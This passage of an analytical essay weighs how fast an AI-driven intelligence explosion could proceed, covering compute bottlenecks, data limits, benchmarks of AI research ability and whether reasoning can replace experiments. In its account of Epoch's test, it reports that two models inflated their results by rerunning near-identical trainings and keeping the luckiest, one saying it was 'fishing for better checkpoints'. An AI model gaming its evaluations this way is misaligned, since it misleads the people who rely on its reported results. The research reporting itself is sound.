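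This is good evidence that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. It doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because the stock grew enormously over those ten years. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If some improvements appear only in large runs, small experiments will miss them.

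Davidson guesses that $\rho$ lies between −0.2 and 0, and that computing power would not hold back the early stages of an explosion much. But in the formula, the exact value of $\rho$ matters more as the amount of thinking grows. Ten times as much thinking gives a 2.8-fold speed-up if $\rho = -0.2$ and a 3.2-fold one if $\rho = 0$. A thousand times as much gives a tenfold speed-up if $\rho = -0.2$ and a 32-fold one if $\rho = 0$. He puts the chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing chips at 10 to 40 percent.

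A commenter on the post raised a problem for both sides. The calculation assumes that AI companies now have a balanced mix of thinking and computing power. If a single slow researcher had all their chips instead, the same formula would imply that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues could make research only about four times as fast. That is absurd, since real companies are already much faster than that. So the ceiling depends on the starting point as well as on $\rho$. One attempt to measure $\rho$ in AI research from changes in prices was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, or using AI agents as the labor to make the experiment cheaper.

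### Data, and the claim that AI would soon learn every job

AI companies also need data. Today's models learn from human writing and from practice tasks that people build, and neither supply could grow fast enough to keep up with an intelligence explosion. Forethought argued in 2026 that this shortage would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and data, so it doesn't depend on an ever-larger supply of text.

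The difficulty is teaching AI things that no human has written about. Models learn about the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs. If AI invents a successor, the next model might have only a few AI-written papers to learn from, and current models learn poorly from so few examples. AI would first have to write a similar amount of material about the new design. Expert demonstrations have a similar limit. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from, but no person can demonstrate superhuman work.

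Forethought's crucial assumption is that these handicaps are equally severe at every stage. Suppose that without them, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both stages take 50 percent longer, they last six months and one and a half months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first. Forethought expects data problems to at most double the length of the explosion.

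The assumption matters less if acceleration is already strong. In this example, with the earlier stage at six months, the later stage would have to become six times as long before the acceleration disappeared. But with $r = 1.2$, each doubling of research effort takes only 13 percent less time than the one before, so a data problem that got about 15 percent worse with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. A reader of the article suggested that AI might also be unable to maintain good research judgment as the research frontier moves until it learns from a few examples as well as people do. In that case, the explosion could not start until AI could learn that well.

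Forethought also claims that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within about a year of the explosion. By then, AI researchers would have invented a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. Such a method should work in many fields, just as the AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. For each job, a thousand people could record their screens and wear head cameras, and in four months AI would have about 300 years of experience. Companies that refused to share their data would fall behind competitors that shared theirs.

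The arithmetic is right, but a thousand people working through the same four months don't gain the experience of one person working for 300 years. If a thousand wheat farmers in Kansas wore cameras from January to April, the recordings wouldn't include a harvest. Recordings of surgeons would show how they replace a hip but not whether the new hip still works ten years later. Old records could fill some of these gaps. The claim is most plausible for jobs made up of short tasks with quick results, such as customer support. Manual jobs would also need capable robots.

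It also depends on a way of learning that doesn't exist yet. Forethought notes that language models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. It isn't sure that training from scratch will ever match people, but it expects at least one of several other methods to succeed. Companies may also hold out for longer than a year. In Forethought's example, three firms would all gain by selling their data, yet each could earn more by being the only one to refuse.

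Even if the claim is true, it concerns work that people already know how to do, and learning that work would not speed up slow experiments.

### Three tests of AI researchers

AI companies already credit their models with much of their research. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work. These are the companies' accounts of their own products, and outside tests have given mixed results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), of METR, find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

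The most favorable result comes from TasteVal, in which Jaffe and Sherburn separate judgment from programming skill. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six attempts per task, and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The best human attempt on each task served as the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

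Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

The models' final scores relative to the experts' have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no acceleration. Both trends can be right because progress slows during a run. Suppose an expert's score climbs quickly for 15 hours and barely rises over the next 25. A model that does slightly better throughout might match the expert's final score after 15 hours instead of 40, which gives a multiplier of 2.7. The three-month trend therefore shows that AI is getting much quicker at reaching a quality that experts can reach, but its best results are improving more slowly.

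Jaffe and Sherburn also let Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which is relevant to the dispute over computing power. The model reached the same scores with about 28 percent less computation for experiments, though its runs cost 53 percent more overall. The confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect, so this is only weak evidence that thinking can replace experiments.

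The three-month trend has a large effect on forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put it into a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chance that improvements in research judgment alone would set off an accelerating explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the trend makes the software loop self-sustaining under most plausible assumptions, but only if AI directs all experiments and no money goes to human researchers. If a third of spending still goes to people, the loop can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries recently made up about a third of the cost of developing an AI model.

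Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. One assumption is that AI improves equally fast at the parts of judgment that TasteVal leaves out, such as deciding which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that kind of judgment by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher.

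*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent a training method. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, to beat a strong existing method. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 made no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training so much that the fair figure was 15 percent. It also seemed to have copied older ideas.

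Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 noted that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, which they had probably read about in training, so they must have had trouble carrying it out.

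Epoch used only one invention, which had succeeded. Many human attempts to invent a training method also fail, and no human team tried the task with the same budget. The test is strong evidence that these models can't reliably match a good human idea, but it doesn't show how often a typical researcher would.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on less clearly defined problems. The research questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of AI use to write its own paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

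The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the eleven had expected errors that the agents couldn't fix. But the agents made poor research decisions. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and spent less than half of their AI budget. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later criticized, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

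Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. However, repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same problems.

### Why the results differ

Weaker models can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to that of the best experts. The same model can therefore choose experiments almost as well as an expert on one kind of problem and fail badly on another.

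On TasteVal, a model usually learns its score within ten minutes of finishing an experiment, whereas the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Jaffe and Sherburn measured part of this difference by hiding the scoring method on four tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts might also have done worse without a score.

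The tests also differ in how much they depend on new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and none contained a component missing from the published literature. But none of the human submissions did either, and 72 percent of the human submissions simply combined existing methods. Forty hours on one chip apparently reward skilled adaptation, so TasteVal can't show whether AI is worse than people at inventing. Epoch's task did require an invention, and the models did poorly. The AI company Prime Intellect found the same pattern when it let recent models do research without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but none found a fundamentally new method.

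*An apple picking model for AI R&D* offers a way to combine these findings. AI makes the easiest improvements first, like someone picking the apples on the lowest branches. It may make them far faster than people do, so its progress looks explosive until the only improvements left are ones it can't make. Cunningham and colleagues show how such a spurt can end. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing power that process needs to almost nothing, training becomes at most twice as efficient.

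How much this matters for take-off depends on where AI progress comes from. If it mostly comes from thousands of small improvements that can be clearly scored, TasteVal is the better guide, and the software loop could soon sustain itself. If it depends on rare ideas like the transformer, the loop could slow down once AI has run out of small improvements to make. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising well-defined scores.

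AI may also get better at finding such ideas, as it has in mathematics, but testing a new model design takes longer than checking a proof with software. Small experiments can hint at whether a design will work at full scale, but to be certain, a company has to train it at that scale, which takes months and a large share of its chips.

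## Can reasoning and simulation replace experiments?

An AI that could work out the best rust-proof coating from chemistry alone would need only one salt-spray test to confirm the result. The speed of a take-off therefore depends partly on how much an AI can learn without running experiments.

The writer Kevin Kelly expects a superhuman AI to learn little from reasoning and simulation alone. In *Thinkism* (2008), he gave this name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering forecasts that a superhuman AI would produce advanced nanotechnology within days of appearing. Kelly objected that nobody could find out how cells age by reading everything biologists have written, because the observations that would settle the question don't exist yet. Getting them requires experiments on living cells, which take days, months or years. A simulated cell could run much faster,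 but researchers would have to check the simulation against real cells, at the pace of real cells. Kelly (2017) still listed the claim that superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions for which he saw no evidence. In another version of the essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he added that solving problems also takes imagination and perseverance, which he expected people to supply. That addition has held up poorly, since AI agents now run experiments for days, but his objection about missing data still applies.

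Kelly agreed that AI would speed up science. His argument works well against breakthroughs in a single day, but a take-off lasting three years has room for about 150 week-long experiments in a row. He also went too far in writing that without a collider, even much cleverer physicists "will know nothing new". In 1964 Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle by reasoning from the mathematics of existing theories. But rival theories also fitted the known facts, and physicists needed a collider that cost billions of dollars to choose between them. They confirmed the particle in 2012.

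### How much can an AI learn from one observation?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite view in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), in which humans represent a fast AI and the beings sending them a message represent us. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second. After about a month and a half, people have recorded 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture of another universe. The next picture arrives ten years later, and physicists spend the years in between working out what laws could have produced the first. The second picture rules out one of their two leading theories, the third forces a major revision of the other, and by the fifth they can predict almost exactly what they will see. The senders live so slowly that all this takes very little time for them, and they never suspect how much the people have learned.

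Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

The mathematics behind this is sound. As with the robot scientist Adam's hypotheses, a yes-or-no observation can be expected to rule out at most half of what remains, so picking one theory out of $N$ equally likely ones takes at least

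$$n \ge \log_2 N$$

observations. Twenty could be enough for a million theories. A single picture contains millions of bits, and a program expressing the equations of general relativity might need only a few thousand. But Yudkowsky notes two conditions. Reaching the limit would take infinite computing power, to try every possible theory, and a bit provides no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

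The second condition is the basis of a reply from 2023 by titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name. How much a video $D$ should change the odds between two theories depends on how differently they predict it:

$$\frac{P(\text{Einstein}\mid D)}{P(\text{Newton}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{Einstein})}{P(D\mid \text{Newton})}\times\frac{P(\text{Einstein})}{P(\text{Newton})}$$

For an apple falling near the ground, the predictions differ by less than one part in a billion, which no webcam can detect. The first fraction on the right is therefore practically 1, and the odds stay practically the same, even with a thousand more hours of video.

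Even Newton's theory is hard to deduce from webcam footage. In that theory all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move closer together. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a meter apart, their attraction would move each of them about a nanometer in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out drafts. titotal also illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory nor relativity, so an AI that deduced relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

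Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity, and a brilliant mathematician might write down its equations without any evidence. But an engineer has to know which theory to use. The people in the story could find this out because the later pictures contradicted some of their theories.

Several researchers have tried to test whether present AI can make Einstein's leap. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an independent researcher trained a language model only on text from before 1900 and showed it phenomena that physicists could observe at the time. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed. It had far less text to learn from than current models do, so its failure is weak evidence about what current models could do. 张 also describes an AI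 model that studied simulated planets obeying Newton's law and came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) concludes that language models are structurally incapable of the leap. They can find patterns in data and deduce consequences from assumptions, but Einstein had too few data to find the pattern and had to invent his assumptions. AI's mathematical results since then make "incapable" look too strong. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the planet study, considers AI's May 2026 disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance. If Einstein made the leap with so few data, Yudkowsky is right that a good enough reasoner can do so.

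Models also do fairly well at finding unfamiliar laws if they can experiment. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funder ARIA, describes a test in which an AI system had up to 24 hours to discover about five invented rules in each simulated world. With GPT-5.5, it found all five rules of the chemistry world. In the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three. The scores are somewhat generous, because ARIA counted the best of three attempts and did not penalize false rules.

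### Six ways to save an experiment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a more practical case in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that a civilization thinking a thousand times as fast as ours would not necessarily invent things a thousand times as fast. But they list six ways that thinking could reduce the time spent waiting for experiments.

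Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can often reuse old data. Their main example is general relativity, which astronomers confirmed during a solar eclipse in 1919 by measuring how much the Sun bends starlight. They argue that the wait for the eclipse, eight years by their count, held up no real progress. In their view, careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right because it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Scientists gave this evidence less weight because Einstein had known about the drift in advance. People need to discount such evidence because they tend to fit theories to results they already know, but an AI could show half of the records to one copy of itself and test that copy's theory on the other half.

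The history supports both sides. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse, Einstein predicted only half the correct amount of bending. He corrected the mistake in 1915 by reasoning his way to a complete theory, before any measurement had exposed it. But his confidence in the finished theory came from Mercury's orbit, where generations of measurements had revealed an unexplained drift of only about a hundredth of a degree per century. No comparable record exists for most of what happens in an aging cell.

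An AI might also find a faster test that is just as reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a civilization with satellites could test relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks. But in 1915 nobody had a satellite or an atomic clock, so that test was decades away. A fast test can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The effect on the heartbeat showed up within days. Doctors could only learn that this fast test was unreliable by running a slower trial that counted deaths, in which patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo.

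Many rough tests, run side by side, can sometimes replace one good test. If each has random error $s$ and a systematic error $b$, the typical error of the average of $n$ tests is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

A test with ten times the random error of a better one needs 100 repeats to match it, which is fine if the repeats take little time and money. Repeating a test doesn't reduce its systematic error, however. If a drug works in mice but not in people, testing it on more mice will only make the wrong answer more precise. When a rough test is a good guide, though, it can save a lot of time. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang et al., 2026) describes a team that could test 30 catalysts in two hours. In five weeks, the team found a record-breaking catalyst for making propylene, using software that learned from the results and chemists who corrected the software. Conventional methods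 would have taken an estimated 60 weeks.

Combining several tests in one also helps, since a fast thinker can untangle complicated results cheaply. During the Covid pandemic, some laboratories mixed samples from several people and tested the mixture, then retested people individually only if it was positive. With groups of $k$ people, of whom a fraction $p$ are infected, the average number of tests per person is

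$$\frac{1}{k} + 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If 1 percent of 1,000 people are infected, pooling their samples in groups of ten reduces the number of tests from 1,000 to about 196. This saves materials but may take longer, because it requires two rounds of testing instead of one. If 30 percent are infected, pooling takes more tests than testing everyone separately. Some experiments also can't share a sample. For example, two drugs given to the same patient may affect each other.

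Another option is to build faster equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion but took 13 years and cost $2.7 billion. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using better methods. The project was only 1.15 times as fast as planned, but the plan may have already assumed that machines would improve. They kept improving after the project ended, and a laboratory can now read a human genome in about a day for less than $1,000. Faster equipment could save more time than any of the other methods, but engineers needed years to build and test these machines.

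Finally, an AI could skip the test and build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers did this with GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that allowed for relativity and one that didn't. But the engineers did run a test. On an early test satellite launched in 1977, they left the correction off for about 20 days, measured how fast the clock ran, and then switched it on. Hedging was easy because there were only two possibilities and a switch could cover both. A machine with ten unknowns, each with three possible values, would have to work in 59,049 cases.

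People already plan more and experiment less when experiments are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast programmers, who constantly try things out because each attempt takes almost no time or money, with the designers of space probes, who plan for years and pack as many instruments as they can into each launch. This is good evidence that experimenters can learn much more from each attempt when they have to. Still, planning hasn't made planetary science as fast as software development, and a probe to the outer planets takes years to arrive however well its designers prepared.

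### What physicists can calculate

As titotal accepts, an AI with internet access can look up the laws of physics instead of deducing them. Current models seem to understand these laws well. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere rechecked 250 AI answers marked wrong on physics tests and found real physics errors in only 12. According to titotal, the harder problem is calculating what the laws imply for a real material.

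titotal's example is the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. Among other things, it determines the color of an LED. The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gives the exact answer in principle. But every electron affects every other, so describing $N$ electrons on a grid with $K$ points in each direction takes about $K^{3N}$ numbers. For the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt and just ten points in each direction, that is $10^{84}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

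Physicists therefore use approximations. A fast one called LDA treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform soup. A better one called GW models their interactions more carefully. The time LDA takes grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the time for GW with the fourth power. titotal assumes that LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core supercomputer:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
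|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, the most thorough version of GW was off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. In 2023 titotal concluded that no existing method could guarantee an error below 1 percent for every material.

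This shows how hard the problem is for known methods, but it doesn't prove that better ones are impossible. Engineers usually need a good answer for one material rather than an exact answer for every material, and that one material may have regularities that make the problem much easier. titotal replies that nobody should assume such a shortcut exists for every problem.

Even a perfect calculation would describe only an ideal material. The band gap of an actual block of silicon also depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure, which someone has to measure because reasoning about silicon in general can't reveal them. Disorder in real powders caused errors in A-Lab's software in a similar way.

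### What machine learning has changed

By 2026, machine learning had greatly cut the computing time for many of these calculations. A machine-learned potential is a model trained on the results of quantum calculations to estimate the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. According to Huerta and colleagues, the time some of these models take grows almost in proportion to the size of the system. Ten times as many atoms take about ten times as long, rather than a thousand times as long. These models don't normally calculate band gaps, but they are very useful for chemistry.

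But most of these models learn from stable molecules and fail badly when chemical bonds break, as they do in every reaction. Huerta and colleagues describe a model that avoids this failure because its developers trained it on breaking and forming bonds. So the models can be extended, but each extension requires new training data. Quantum computers might one day supply very accurate data, though the results so far are mainly estimates of how long future machines would take to compute it.

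The training data also limit accuracy, because a model that learns from an approximate method learns its errors too. One remedy is to improve the method. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a model called Skala to supply the part of the standard quantum calculation that physicists have to approximate. It learned from slower and much more accurate calculations. For the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, it came close to the accuracy of experiments with roughly the usual amount of computation. Small molecules are a much easier case than most of the materials engineers care about.

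Catalysts show how far simulation can now go. Song, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Autonomous heterogeneous catalyst discovery with a self-evolving multi-agent digital twin*, report that machine-learned models can calculate how strongly a molecule sticks to a surface at about one six-thousandth of the usual cost, with an error of about 0.1 electronvolts. That sounds small, but reaction rates depend exponentially on energy:

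$$\text{rate} \propto e^{-E/k_BT}$$

Here $E$ is the energy barrier, $T$ the temperature and $k_B$ a constant. An error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate about 50-fold at room temperature and about fourfold at 800 kelvin.

Song and colleagues combined such models with AI agents that simulate a working catalyst in 5 to 30 minutes. For seven known systems, every prediction was between half and twice the measured value, and those values ranged over four orders of magnitude. The agents also proposed a nickel catalyst that would make propylene about five times as fast as a standard platinum one, but only simulation supports this claim. A good next test would be to publish predictions for a dozen new catalysts before anyone makes them.

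Even an imperfect simulation can save a lot of laboratory work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate materials are good, and a simulation passes nine of the good ones and 99 of the 990 bad ones. The laboratory then has 108 candidates to test instead of 1,000, and one in 12 will work instead of one in 100. If the simulation passed only 1% of the bad ones, nearly half of the remaining candidates would work. The laboratory would still have to test them, but a project that needed 30 rounds might need only two or three.

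### AlphaFold

Both essays from 2008 mention protein folding. Kelly quotes a forecast in which a superhuman AI solves the problem in a few hours, and Yudkowsky's characters solve the aliens' equivalent by thinking about it for a century. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold system could predict many shapes about as accurately as experiments measure them. Two years later DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories had determined the shapes of about 200,000 in half a century.

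AlphaFold is the best real example of computation replacing experiments. It also suggests that a problem can be solved even when the exact calculation is out of reach. AlphaFold uses learned patterns to predict a protein's structure, which is much faster than simulating every atom as the protein folds. Few people had expected such accurate results so soon.

But Kelly could fairly reply that AlphaFold depended on decades of earlier experiments. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined, most of them after 1971, when scientists founded a public archive for such data. AlphaFold also draws on the results of evolution by comparing each protein with its relatives in other species, and it does worse when few relatives are known.

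AlphaFold therefore shows that an AI trained on a large archive of experiments can answer far more questions than the experiments were meant to, in this case about a thousand times as many. It doesn't show that an AI could have solved the problem without the archive. How often AI can repeat this depends on how many fields have a similar archive, with thousands of reliable answers to the same kind of question in a standard format. Most fields don't have one, although self-driving laboratories could produce some.

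The predictions also cover only one step of a longer process. A biologist who knows a protein's shape still has to find out what it does in a living cell, and whether a drug that blocks it helps patients. AlphaFold removed a bottleneck in structural biology but did not shorten clinical trials.

### Expertise, feedback and chaos

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) examines how much better than people an AI could become at prediction. It starts from research on human experts, who learn to recognize which details of a situation matter only if their field has regular patterns and they soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback daily and become good at their work, while intelligence analysts often never get it and benefit much less from experience. An AI would face the same difficulty with questions whose answers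 arrive late or not at all.

Some systems are also hard to predict however much feedback there is. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring today's conditions 1,000 times as accurately extends the forecast by about 20 days, and another 20 days takes another factor of 1,000. Better reasoning can't make up for this, because the missing information has to come from measurement. Reasoning can sometimes avoid the need for such a forecast. A pilot can land a plane without predicting every gust, but still has to observe what happens and correct course.

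Sotala doubts that people are close to these limits. He cites a forecasting tournament on world events, scored so that 0 is perfect and always forecasting 50 percent earns 0.5. After the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. A year later the superforecasters reached 0.07, roughly the score for always giving 81 percent to the outcome that happened. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects, so much of their advantage came from reasoning better about public information. Yet accuracy on political events falls toward chance three to five years ahead. Better reasoning lengthened the range of useful forecasts from months to perhaps a year, and nobody knows how much further an AI could extend it.

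### Which questions allow substitution

Reasoning and simulation can replace most experiments when known laws determine the answer and computers can calculate it accurately enough, as with a satellite's orbit. They can also do so when an archive contains many similar cases, as with the shape of a natural protein. They help less when the answer depends on something nobody has measured, such as the impurities in a sample or a drug's effect after ten years, or when conditions are unlike any in the data, where both theories and trained models tend to fail. Much of engineering falls between these cases. Simulation can reduce a thousand candidates to a dozen, but someone still has to build and test the dozen.

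The dispute matters most for molecular nanotechnology, which the fastest take-off scenarios assume an AI could design almost without trial and error. The laws that govern molecular machines are well known, which favors Yudkowsky. But the machines would be unlike anything in existing archives, and their parts would have to work together. If a design depends on ten independent predictions, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, it has about a 35 percent chance of working the first time. If each prediction has a 99 percent chance, the design has about a 90 percent chance. An AI could improve its odds by testing parts separately and preparing several designs. A few dozen week-long rounds of tests would still allow a fast take-off, but they would give people months to notice what was happening.

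## Physical limits by field, and how far they can be widened

However well an AI reasons, the experiments it still needs take time, for four reasons. Some depend on slow processes. For example, a test of whether a drug helps mice live longer can't finish until the mice have grown old. Some experiments need scarce equipment, such as a particle collider. Others need workers or materials that are in short supply, such as a technician to change the plates or a few grams of a rare enzyme. Regulations also delay some experiments. A company must show the regulator results from safety studies before it tests a new drug on people, for example.

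The table gives typical times. The figures for cells and animals come from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Amodei, who knows them from an earlier career in biology. The figure for human trials comes from MIT Technology Review, as cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

| Step | Typical time | Main limits | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells for an experiment | Days to weeks | Own duration | Amodei |
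| Animal study | Months or more | Own duration | Amodei |
| Human trials of a new drug | 7 years in all | Own duration, patients, rules | Newsroom America |
| Battery aging test | About 8 months | Own duration | 1,000 charge cycles of 6 hours each |
| A chip's passage through a factory | About 3 months | Own duration, equipment | A thousand or more steps in sequence |
| Building a particle collider | 14 years | Equipment, materials | Large Hadron Collider, approved in 1994 and switched on in 2008 |

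Some of these times can be shortened more than others. A silicon wafer spends a good part of its three months waiting between machines, and factories can already move an urgent batch to the front of the line. The seven years of human trials include recruiting patients, negotiating with hospitals and planning the next trial, as well as treating patients and tracking the results. A battery test consists almost entirely of charging and discharging.

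### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei proposes asking how much a task gains from more intelligence, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. An air force with plenty of pilots and few planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low.

Amodei lists five limiting factors. Processes in the outside world run at their own speed, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone also limit what can be done. Finally, there are physical laws, which cannot be changed. Amodei expects most of the other limits to loosen with time, because intelligence can also be used to build a bigger accelerator or develop a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment.

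Dario Amodei's best-known estimate is about biology. He supposes that millions of AI geniuses in a data center work at 10 to 100 times human speed and direct experiments through robots or people. He guesses that they would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei's argument rests on a few major discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, new kinds of microscope and mRNA vaccines. He thinks that scientists make about one a year, that together these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that talent limits how often they happen. He notes that the same few people often make several, that many of the projects were small and cheap, and that some discoveries came years later than they could have. Because most don't depend on one another, he thinks AI could pursue many at once and make them at least ten times as often.

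He is "very skeptical" that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, but open to the idea that it could fit a thousand years into five or ten, which is at least as fast a pace. He thinks almost any number of projects can run side by side, but each has a fixed delay because its experiments need a certain number of rounds, and a single year is too short for those rounds.

Amodei cites CRISPR as evidence that greater intelligence could speed up discovery, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests. Researchers noticed its strange repeated DNA in bacteria in 1987, but experiments didn't show that it belonged to an immune system until 2007. Researchers found another essential part in 2011 and turned the system into an editing tool in 2012. A cleverer biologist might have shortened this process, but much of the 25 years went into learning things that nobody could have deduced in 1987.

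The estimate also requires the rest of biology to keep up. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its current speed. If the two halves add up, biology moves 5.5 times as fast. If the second half has to follow the first, as drug trials follow a discovery about a disease, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.8 times. Better tools have not been enough so far. The cost of reading DNA has fallen enormously, yet the cost of developing a drug doubles about every nine years, according to a paper from OpenAI.

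### Would robots or nanotechnology remove the limits?

Some readers argued that Amodei was too cautious, because AI would not stop at slightly better than the best humans, and much better AI would find ways around limits that look fixed today. An AI using robots could carry out experiments at least ten times as fast as one that has to work through people. If molecular nanotechnology is possible, AI might develop it fairly soon and use it to speed up experiments far more.

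Amodei partly anticipates this in a footnote to the essay. He expects AI to improve AI, but thinks the effect on other sciences will be smaller than it seems, because factors other than intelligence will limit them.

How much robots help depends on what is delaying an experiment. If a cell culture is ready on Friday evening, a robot can start the next step immediately instead of leaving it in the incubator until Monday morning, but it can't make the cells divide faster. Nanotechnology might eventually do more, for example by measuring the inside of a living cell without killing it, but it would first have to be developed in laboratories that run at today's speeds.

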